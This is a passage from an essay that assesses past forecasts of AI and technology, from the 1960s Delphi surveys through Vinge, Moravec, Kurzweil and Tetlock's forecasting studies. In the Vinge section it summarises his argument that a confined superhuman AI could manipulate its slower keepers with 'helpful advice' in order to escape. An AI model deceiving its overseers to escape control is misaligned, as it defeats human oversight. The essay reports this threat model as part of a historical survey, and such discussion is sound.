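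The panel also got the order of events wrong, expecting office automation to displace a quarter of the work force before computers could translate properly or interpret symptoms. Computers could do many office tasks decades before anyone could show an effect of that size, and the number of people employed in the United States has roughly doubled since 1964. Almost all the panel considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheavals, but the majority thought countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. No such disruption followed, though countermeasures had little to do with that. The panel gave a moderate to high probability to a law cutting the working week by 20%, and a moderate one to a law lowering the retirement age by five years. The United States passed neither, and in 1983 Congress raised the age for full Social Security benefits.

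The population panel did better. Four years after von Foerster's paper, its median forecast was that world population would grow more slowly than past trends implied and eventually level off without famine. Gordon and Helmer wondered whether this was too optimistic, given the doubts about birth control and food distribution, but growth did slow. They judged from the spread of the panel's answers that the acceptance of birth control was the least predictable factor.

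Nine years later, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) put similar questions to AI specialists in another Delphi survey, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They listed hypothetical products, including systems for diagnosis, tutoring and arbitration, and asked for separate dates for the prototype and the commercial version of each. They also asked whether each application was possible and desirable. Separating the dates was an improvement because a successful prototype may not lead to a widely used product. In a test in the 1970s, for example, a Stanford program called MYCIN recommended antibiotics about as well as specialists did, but hospitals never used it routinely.

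Forecasts about tutoring and arbitration need tighter definitions before anyone can score them. Computers were already drilling pupils in arithmetic in the 1960s, but a program that finds out why a pupil is confused and changes its explanation is much harder to build. Software that suggests a settlement needs only the cooperation of the two parties, but to impose one it would need legal authority, which no technical advance can supply.

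### What other researchers expected

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% for twenty years or less, 32% for twenty to fifty years, and 42% for more than fifty years. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

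Only about a quarter of these researchers expected a timetable like those in Simon's or Minsky's famous statements. Armstrong and colleagues cite the survey as one piece of evidence that experts who choose to publish predictions may differ from the rest of their field. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) reports that forecasts in general look fairly similar over time, apart from a handful of early and somewhat optimistic ones.

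But nearly three in five of Michie's respondents also gave dates that were too early. They expected human-level AI within fifty years of 1972, and in 2022 no computer could do the full range of an adult's intellectual work. The other 42% have been right so far, though they could include people who expected human-level AI in 2030 and others who expected it in 2500. Michie did not ask respondents how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration.

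By the time of Michie's 1972 survey, the field had suffered several disappointments. In 1966, for instance, an official American committee reported no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the government cancelled its funding for the work. Some of Michie's respondents may have been more optimistic ten years earlier. McCarthy probably was, since Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

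There was also caution in the early 1960s, some of it from prominent people. Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said he would bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 computer could read printed letters faster than a person. He gave no deadline, and John Pierce, who was head of research at Bell Labs but had no expertise in AI, asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

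The best-known forecasts therefore make researchers seem more optimistic than they were. Most early publications on AI didn't predict when human-level machines would arrive, and Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason to write about the question. Researchers as a whole still expected these machines too early, but their error was decades smaller than that of the field's most famous members.

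### Dreyfus and the other sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus became the field's most famous critic with "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", his 1965 report for RAND. He described a pattern in which early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and predicted that the current optimism would fade in the same way. He thought good chess programs were still a long way off. He explained that progress would stall because people use context to interpret ambiguous sentences and recognise objects through processes they are not aware of, so programmers could not simply write down the rules. He was largely right about all of this, including the reasons.

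Dreyfus's mistake was to treat the difficulties of the programs of his day as limits on computers in general. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought researchers would eventually have to consider machines that were not digital. Digital computers have since beaten the best human players at chess and learned to translate ordinary text. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more generously, arguing that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with explicit symbolic rules. Armstrong and colleagues reject later reinterpretations of this kind and judge him by what he wrote in 1965. Their standard is fairer for scoring forecasts, since they would not let Simon revise his wording either.

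Dreyfus would have been hard to pick as the better forecaster at the time. He was an outsider with no training in computing, he ridiculed the people he criticised, and other sceptics had much weaker arguments. In a 1961 book, for example, the librarian Mortimer Taube appealed to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Taube did not explain why the theorem should stop a machine from thinking if it does not stop a brain. He also seemed to argue that machines could not learn, though he admitted that some programs already learned to play checkers.

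Shannon's comments at the 1961 discussion have proved more accurate than any of these. He said computers were poor at recognising patterns and using judgment, and that these tasks might need a different type of machine, in which large groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple, describable job. Today's neural networks spread their work across many components in roughly this way, although they run as software on the digital computers that Dreyfus had given up on. In 1963 Shannon also wrote that he doubted attempts to imitate the brain's networks would produce anything spectacular in the next decade or two, and they did not.

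## 1983–2005: Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil date the singularity

In January 1983 Vernor Vinge wrote in the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a kind of singularity. He gave no year until 1993, and by 2005 the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published dates too. These forecasters could extrapolate from a measured trend, the falling cost of computing, whereas Simon and Good had extrapolated from a few early programs or from evolution.

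### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge presented his 1993 essay at a NASA symposium in March of that year. Its abstract predicted that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence;
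- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvements to the human brain.

Vinge was more confident because he saw four routes, only one of which has to succeed. But the first three depend largely on better hardware, so a halt in hardware progress would delay all three.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge added fixed dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

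Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023. In the body of the essay, he predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would be created in that time, and it was not. In the abstract, he predicted only the means to create it, so a defender could argue that the computers of 2023 were powerful enough and lacked only the right program. His other window, to 2030, is still open, despite claims in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity has begun.

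It is hard to judge whether Vinge's prediction came true through human-computer links. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, the predicted event had already happened when he wrote, and he didn't offer a stricter standard.

Vinge was surer that nobody could prevent the singularity. He argued that automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country banning it would only let another get there first. He thought confining a superhuman machine would also fail, and asked readers to imagine being imprisoned by keepers who think a million times more slowly than they do. One of the keepers' days would feel like 2,700 years to the prisoner, who could use the time to devise "helpful advice" that led to escape. Vinge also thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe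 would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and he considered human extinction possible.

Vinge expected linking people with computers to be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and giving people network access without tying them to a desk. Both developments followed, but neither made anyone superhuman in Vinge's sense. Garry Kasparov played a match between human-computer teams in 1998, and smartphones later provided the mobile network access.

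He also wrote that his forecast could fail if the brain was far more powerful than most people assumed. In that case, computer performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could no longer automate the design of increasingly complex chips. The speed of individual processors did level off around 2005, but mainly because of heat, and manufacturers kept raising total performance by running more processors side by side.

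### From a retina to a year

Vinge cited Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, for the hardware trend. Moravec (1998) set out the full calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measuring computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals reporting edges and movement, and refreshes them about ten times a second.
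2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.
4. A machine with human abilities makes economic sense only if it costs less than a person, which Moravec took to mean about $1,000 for its "brain".
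5. The computing power that $1,000 buys had been doubling every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. If the trend continued, home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer. That is one thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured the fraction, so a result ten times larger or smaller might have seemed plausible too.

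Other methods give much higher totals. Moravec's paper says that the brain has 100 trillion connections between neurons and that a neuron can fire 1,000 times a second. Counting every pulse at every connection as one operation gives 10^17 operations a second, a thousand times his estimate. Moravec had anticipated this objection. His estimate was for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons, not for simulations of the neurons themselves. Nobody had written such programs for most of the brain, so nobody could check how much less computation they would need.

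An error of this size moves the date less than one might expect. If computing power doubles every *T* years, the delay is

delay = *T* × log₂(error factor)

A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024), which means a delay of 15 years at one doubling every 1.5 years. The table starts from 500 MIPS, Moravec's figure for the power available to an individual AI program in 1998.

| Doubling time | Year of reaching 10^14 | Year of reaching 10^17 |
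|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2016 | 2026 |
| 1.5 years | 2024 | 2039 |
| 2 years | 2033 | 2053 |

The doubling time matters about as much as the brain estimate. Vinge reported a still wider disagreement at a 1992 workshop. Some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others thought they might be ten billion times too weak. Those views differ by a factor of ten million, or 35 years at 1.5 years per doubling. Most participants expected hardware to match the brain between 2002 and 2032, close to Vinge's own window. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also compared brain estimates with hardware trends, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

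Judged against his own estimate, Moravec's forecast of processing speed was good. In January 2025 the chip company Nvidia launched a $1,999 graphics card that does about 105 trillion calculations per second. That price is roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Calculations on a graphics card are not quite the same as the instructions Moravec counted, however. He also called for 100 million megabytes of memory, about 3,000 times what the card has, and the card did not come with software that could do everything a person can.

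### How Moravec's date moved

Moravec had been making this calculation since the early 1970s. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) is his candid account of how the answer changed.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
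| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec recalled that by the end of the 1970s he had given up on an Apollo-style project and expected a supercomputer to be powerful enough in about twenty years. But his 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, said that electronics could close the gap in ten years and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade".

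Moravec's date moved 46 years later in about a quarter of a century, mostly because he assumed a much cheaper machine, though the change looks like a forecaster postponing a failed prediction. In 1974 he found that the cost of transistors was falling a hundredfold per decade. At that rate, the price of a $3 billion machine takes about 32 years to fall to $1,000, and a brain estimate 100 times higher adds ten more. Together these account for 42 of the 46 years. His trend held up better than his assumption that a government would pay for the machine.

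### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil extended Moravec's trend in both directions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) traced the exponential growth of computing power per dollar back to the machines that counted the 1890 US census. Moore's law describes only the fifth technology to continue the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He called this pattern the "law of accelerating returns", his version of the accelerating-change argument, and held that every information technology follows it.

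In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil expected an affordable computer to match the brain's power by 2019 and machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. His measure of human-level intelligence is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass by 2029, and the bet's rules make this prediction unusually easy to check. Three judges will each interview one machine and three people, spending two hours with each. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and be ranked at least as human as two of the people.

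In *The Singularity is Near* (2005), Kurzweil dated the singularity itself to 2045 by comparing the power of new computers with that of all human brains. He estimated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, so a world spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would add 10^35 each year. He put one brain at 10^16 and rounded the population up to ten billion, which gives 10^26 for all human brains together. One year's new machines would therefore have a billion times the power of all human brains, a change he considered profound enough to call the singularity.

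This calculation does not require machines to design better machines, and unlike von Foerster's equation, it has no date at which growth becomes infinite. It also treats a billion times more computation as a billion times more intelligence. If Kurzweil had set his threshold at a thousand times instead of a billion, the same curve would have given an earlier year.

The open dates of the two men are easy to confuse, because they describe different events.

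| Forecaster | Event | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Home computers match the brain's processing power | Before 2030 | Roughly reached in speed, not in memory |
| Moravec | Machines match people at everything, including movement and social skills | About 2048 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He thought that at the 1998 rate the water would cover the peaks within half a century. He thus expected a machine with every human skill about twenty years after hardware became sufficient, while Kurzweil expected one to pass the Turing test ten years after.

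### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that having powerful enough hardware does not guarantee having the software. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Vinge expected the software to be difficult, and thought self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was much more powerful than the brain.

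Moravec answered that computers became 100,000 times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but AI researchers had to use ever cheaper machines, so their programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. Once that figure began to double every year, programs learned to read print, recognise speech and steer cars. The timing fits his claim, although learning methods improved in the same years. In an exchange hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace. If it was the typical researcher's, he said, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. The later success of neural networks trained on very large computers has made Moravec's general claim much more credible than it looked in 1998, but it does not show how many years after the hardware the software will arrive.

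Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the software objection more specific in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (*MIT Technology Review*, 2011). They argued that human-level software requires a scientific understanding of how the mind works, and that progress toward this understanding slows because each advance reveals more detail to explain. They called this effect the "complexity brake". They expected people at the end of the century to still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

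Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that software had improved even faster than hardware in some fields. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving one production-planning problem, with a factor of about 1,000 due to hardware and about 43,000 due to better algorithms. He also argued that the brain's initial design has to fit into the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, so most of the brain's detail must come from repeated patterns and learning. Moravec had made a similar argument.

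The planning problem was a single favourable case, and a short design can still be very hard to discover. But Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that so much required understanding the mind first. Developers have since built programs that converse, translate and write software without knowing in detail how people, or even the programs themselves, do these things. Allen and Greaves's forecast for the end of the century cannot yet be judged.

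Another objection is that exponential growth in real technologies ends in an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows one. He wrote that when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, the pressure to find a replacement produced the transistor, and that three-dimensional chips would likewise replace flat ones. Moravec recalled that experienced engineers had wrongly predicted the end of chip progress in the mid-1970s, and that the same worries had returned in 1996. These cases are a reason to doubt predictions that progress is about to end, but four successful replacements don't guarantee that a fifth will arrive on time.

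Kurzweil claimed that the growth rate of computing was itself rising. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu argues that this claim depended on adding one very old data point to a series about silicon chips. At the time, even undergraduate courses taught that the gains in speed from smaller transistors were about to shrink. Luu also checked Kurzweil's 2001 claim that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy per year and would be gaining more than a year annually within ten years. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the predicted acceleration did not happen.

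Critics have also attacked Kurzweil's charts of milestones, which run from the first living cells to the computer and show the gaps between events shrinking along a straight line. The line depends on which events the author chooses. Suppose a historian picks one event from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and so on. The time from each event to the next is then always 90% of the earlier event's age, which gives a straight line on a graph like Kurzweil's, whatever the events were. A historian in the year 1000 could have drawn the same line, ending in the year 1000. Kurzweil answered by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including an encyclopedia and a museum, and found a similar pattern. The pattern therefore doesn't come from one person's choice of events, but it could still come from a habit the compilers share, since almost everyone remembers and records recent events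 in more detail.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for a machine passing the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity. He pointed to neural networks whose abilities had grown with computing power and data, a better answer to the software objection than any he had in 2005. The book describes the singularity as people merging with machines and expanding their intelligence millions of times. That is harder to verify than a machine passing the Turing test, and it differs from what he calculated to arrive at 2045.

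### Scoring the predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book made many short-term predictions, so he has a track record that Vinge lacks. Stuart Armstrong organised volunteers to judge the book's predictions for 2009 in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), and later repeated the exercise with its predictions for 2019. The judges rated each statement as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. The table combines true with weakly true, and false with weakly false.

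| Judges | Target year | Statements | True | False | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% "partially correct" | None |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 11% |
| Volunteers from the website Youtopia | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of all their ratings, which numbered 531 from the nine volunteers and 3,078 for 2019. The nine rated the statements in random order, which makes their result more reliable than Youtopia's. The negative ratings were also more emphatic for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 52% of the ratings were plain "false" and only 12% plain "true".

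Kurzweil's score for 2009 is about twice as high as the volunteers'. He defended it by saying that his predictions were for decades, not single years, so 12 that were a few years early counted as "essentially correct". That explains little of the gap, because Armstrong also accepted anything that had come true by 2011. Most of it comes from Kurzweil reading his predictions more generously than someone planning a business in 1999 would have. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted phones in pockets and music players pinned to blouses. He also counted cameras and MP3 players towards his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard.

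The volunteers' scores can also be too generous. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A judge marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50% on the pair, although the second prediction was obvious. Luu accepted only statements that were true as written, and gave him 7% on a different list of predictions from Wikipedia. None of these scores has a baseline, so nobody knows how well an ordinary engineer would have done in 1999.

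Armstrong did not report separate totals for hardware and daily life, but the individual statements for 2019 show different kinds of error.

| Statement for 2019 | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An affordable computer matches the brain, at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | Hardware | False |
| Lattices of carbon nanotubes are a common form of circuit | Hardware | False, since chips were still silicon |
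| Electronic memory has fully replaced rotating disks | Hardware | False, though it had in most new laptops |
| Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes | Daily life | False, by unanimous vote |
| A fully convincing artificial sense of touch is widely available | Daily life | False, by unanimous vote |
| People use strong encryption, but privacy remains a major political issue | Daily life | True, according to nearly all judges |

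The book priced the brain-equivalent computer at $1,000 in one place and $4,000 in another. A critical blog post, *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), took the higher price, about $6,000 in 2019 money, and found that even an Apple computer costing over $10,000 was about 1,000 times too slow. The Apple was a poor choice, because five of the fastest consumer graphics cards cost about $6,000 and could do some 67 trillion calculations per second, though that was still 300 times too few. By Moravec's estimate of the brain, the same cards had two-thirds of the computing power needed. Kurzweil had the trend roughly right, but his prediction failed because his estimate of the brain was 200 times higher than Moravec's.

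The predictions about virtual reality remain wrong even with such an adjustment. All five statements that the judges unanimously called false were about it, and so was one of Kurzweil's shorter-term forecasts. Marcott, in *Prediction*, reports that Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010 because they would be small enough to embed in everyday things. Faster chips were not enough to make people want displays in their glasses. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil had done better on software, such as speech recognition and translation apps, which became good enough only shortly before 2019.

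Kurzweil had also predicted that most teaching would take place at a distance by 2019. The judges were told to ignore the pandemic, so they had to rate the prediction on how schools taught in 2019, when it was false. Within the first few months of 2020, schools in much of the world were teaching by video, using computers and networks they already had in 2019.

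## Experts scored over 5, 10 and 25 years: Tetlock's studies

Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019 came without probabilities or a baseline, so the volunteers who judged them could do little more than count hits and misses. Philip Tetlock had been collecting forecasts with both probabilities and a baseline since the 1980s. These forecasts concern politics and economics, not technology, but when Open Philanthropy looked for sound studies of long-range forecasts, Tetlock's projects seemed to be the closest match.

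### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They included journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts, according to a review that the blogger ayjay (2010) quotes. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get their cooperation, and he held no contest with public winners. The study therefore measured their ordinary judgment, which may not have been their best.

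Each expert made forecasts about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it, so Tetlock could compare specialists with educated outsiders on the same questions. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that a question typically had three possible outcomes, and the expert rated each from 0 to 10 so that the ratings added up to 10. For example, the outcomes for economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Other questions covered elections, defence spending, the Gulf War and whether American technology shares were in a bubble.

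*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives the total as about 29,000 predictions, while the review on ayjay's blog gives 82,361. The larger figure probably includes the three ratings for each question as separate predictions, since a third of it is about 27,500.

Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The table uses scores that Open Philanthropy took from the book. "Short-term" means one or two years ahead, and "long-term" usually means three to five. Better forecasts have lower calibration scores and higher discrimination scores.

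| Forecasts | Calibration score | Average gap between probability and frequency | Discrimination score | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, short-term | 0.023 | 15 points | 0.027 | 16% |
| Specialists, long-term | 0.026 | 16 points | 0.021 | 13% |
| Outsiders, short-term | 0.024 | 15 points | 0.023 | 14% |
| Outsiders, long-term | 0.020 | 14 points | 0.021 | 13% |

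Specialists had a small advantage over outsiders when forecasting one or two years ahead, but none at three to five years, where their calibration was slightly worse. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2006) quotes Tetlock's conclusion that, beyond a minimum, expertise in world politics "translates less into forecasting accuracy than it does into overconfidence".

Tetlock also compared the experts with simple rules and statistical models. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that a rule that the recent past would continue did better than the experts, and that the more sophisticated models did far better.

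### Hedgehogs, foxes and television

The experts' style of thinking affected their accuracy more than their specialism did. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place each expert on a scale from hedgehog to fox, names he took from an old Greek saying. Hedgehogs know one big thing, apply it to new subjects, lose patience with people who disagree, and are confident in their long-term forecasts. Foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories, and change their minds more readily. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, but that both types did worse than the simple rules.

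Experts who disliked leaving questions open, as hedgehogs tend to, were especially likely to exaggerate their accuracy on longer-range forecasts within their field. They were also reluctant to admit mistakes. Someone who derives the date of the singularity from a single law of progress is making this type of forecast, though this does not prove the law wrong.

Tetlock noticed that the media favor almost the opposite of the qualities that go with good judgment. A hedgehog who offers a clear story, and perhaps a date, is easier to quote than a fox who weighs six considerations and arrives at a probability of 60%. Confident forecasters also seldom suffer for their errors, because they can say that the event almost happened or will still happen.

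The World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future* quotes the critic Louis Menand, who summed up the result by saying that accuracy falls as self-confidence and renown rise. Television producers may choose confident people, or appearing on television may make people more confident, and we can't tell from the forecasts alone which matters more. Tetlock thinks hedgehogs can still be useful because they develop bold theories and raise awkward questions that foxes can then weigh against one another.

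### What the book did not show

Many retellings make the experts look worse than Tetlock found them to be. Gardner, a journalist who later wrote a book with Tetlock, reported that the average expert was "about as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee". The New Atlantis quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that specialists did worse than monkeys choosing evenly among the options.

A chimp that gives all three outcomes the same probability has a discrimination score of zero, and every group in the table scored above that. The retellings are still understandable, because specialists did poorly on long-term forecasts. Their calibration penalty was 0.026 and their discrimination credit was 0.021, so they lost slightly more through overconfidence than they gained through knowledge. Someone who knew only how often each kind of outcome occurs, and always stated that frequency, would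 have scored a little better, but a chimp doesn't have that information.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would consider dumb, and that experts would have looked much better if he had included them. He is right that easy questions would have improved the experts' results relative to chance. It is less clear that they would have helped experts against the simple rules, which would have answered most of them correctly too.

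Tetlock himself encouraged a different misreading. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Gardner, he said that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. But specialists' discrimination fell by only about a fifth between the short-term and long-term forecasts, and outsiders' calibration improved. By 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so the results could not show whether ten-year forecasting works.

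### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's next project measured how well people forecast when they are trying to win. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which five research teams answered hundreds of questions about world events, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won the tournament.

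Each year the project picked out the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. About 70% kept that status the following year. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. The project also randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to test what improved forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that training in probability and common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and that working in teams or prediction markets improved it by roughly another 10%.

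The gap between ordinary forecasters and superforecasters was widest long before a question closed. Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart from an unpublished report by the project that measures discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters were close to chance, while superforecasters were clearly better and did roughly as well as they did at 125 days. Just before closing, both groups were almost always right. Kokotajlo cites another comparison, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

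The chart shows that superforecasters lost little accuracy between four months and a year, but it is thin evidence that they would still be good at ten years, because most of the project's questions ran for only one to six months. Over a few months, a forecaster usually knows who governs each country and when the next vote takes place, and many questions depend on whether something already under way will finish in time. A forecaster looking 25 years ahead has to allow for new leaders, and possibly for new parties and borders.

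Long-range forecasters also get less practice. A volunteer who answers questions lasting a few months can learn from hundreds of results in a few years, but someone who makes 25-year forecasts may see only one or two sets of results in a career. Kokotajlo contrasts information about the weather, which is useless within days, with information about the climate, which remains useful for decades. How fast accuracy falls therefore depends on the subject, so measuring it over months in one subject is a poor guide to how fast it falls over decades in another.

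### Bombs and borders after 25 years

Tetlock collected a few 25-year forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and the last of them came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, published in a journal in 2024.

In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, and to prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Four of them counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question about a slightly different list of 21, and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Eleven of them counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation and nine as specialists in borders. In both years, the rest were well-educated generalists.

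Over the whole period, three countries on the nuclear lists met the criterion: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change. The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and years ahead | Always predicting no change | Always predicting the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
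| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base rate was hard to beat because it used the actual frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. Both groups beat it on both subjects in their 10-year and 25-year forecasts.

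On nuclear weapons, specialists were clearly better than generalists. In their 25-year forecasts, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that came true and 9% to those that did not, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists had no advantage. They gave 37% to the changes that happened, while generalists gave 41%, and both groups gave 14% to those that did not.

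Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the state of the science. Physics and engineering determine what a country needs to build a bomb, and outsiders can often see whether it has a weapons programme. Nobody has equally firm knowledge of what makes a province secede. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

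The researchers had expected specialists to raise too many false alarms, since people who study a danger benefit professionally when it seems large. On nuclear weapons, however, specialists raised fewer false alarms than generalists. Specialists were wrong in 15 of the 66 cases (23%) where they gave a probability above 50%, and generalists in 37 of 83 (45%). Specialists also missed fewer of the real cases. On borders, the false-alarm rates were 24% for specialists and 27% for generalists, and both groups more often gave low probabilities to changes that then happened.

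The evidence for this is slight. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, so knowing a few facts about South Asia and North Korea could explain most of the specialists' advantage. The main statistical tests on nuclear weapons used 126 combinations of country and period, but these are not independent, because a country that tests a bomb within ten years has also tested one within 25.

The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. Their samples were small, their measure of expertise was crude, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. The probability scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to round down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers also chose subjects on which forecasters had a fair chance of success, in what they call a placid period of history. They offer the study only as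 a demonstration that some skill at long-range forecasting is possible.

Errors on borders also grew about two and a half times as fast as errors on nuclear weapons. The researchers extended the curves beyond 25 years and found that just after the fifty-year mark, border forecasters would do no better than someone who always says 50%. Nuclear specialists would still be well ahead of that baseline after a century. The curves were fitted to only three horizons, so they could easily be wrong.

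### How a small yearly risk adds up

Anyone who forecasts a rare event over several decades has to work out how yearly risks combine. If an event has the same probability *f* every year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* years is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

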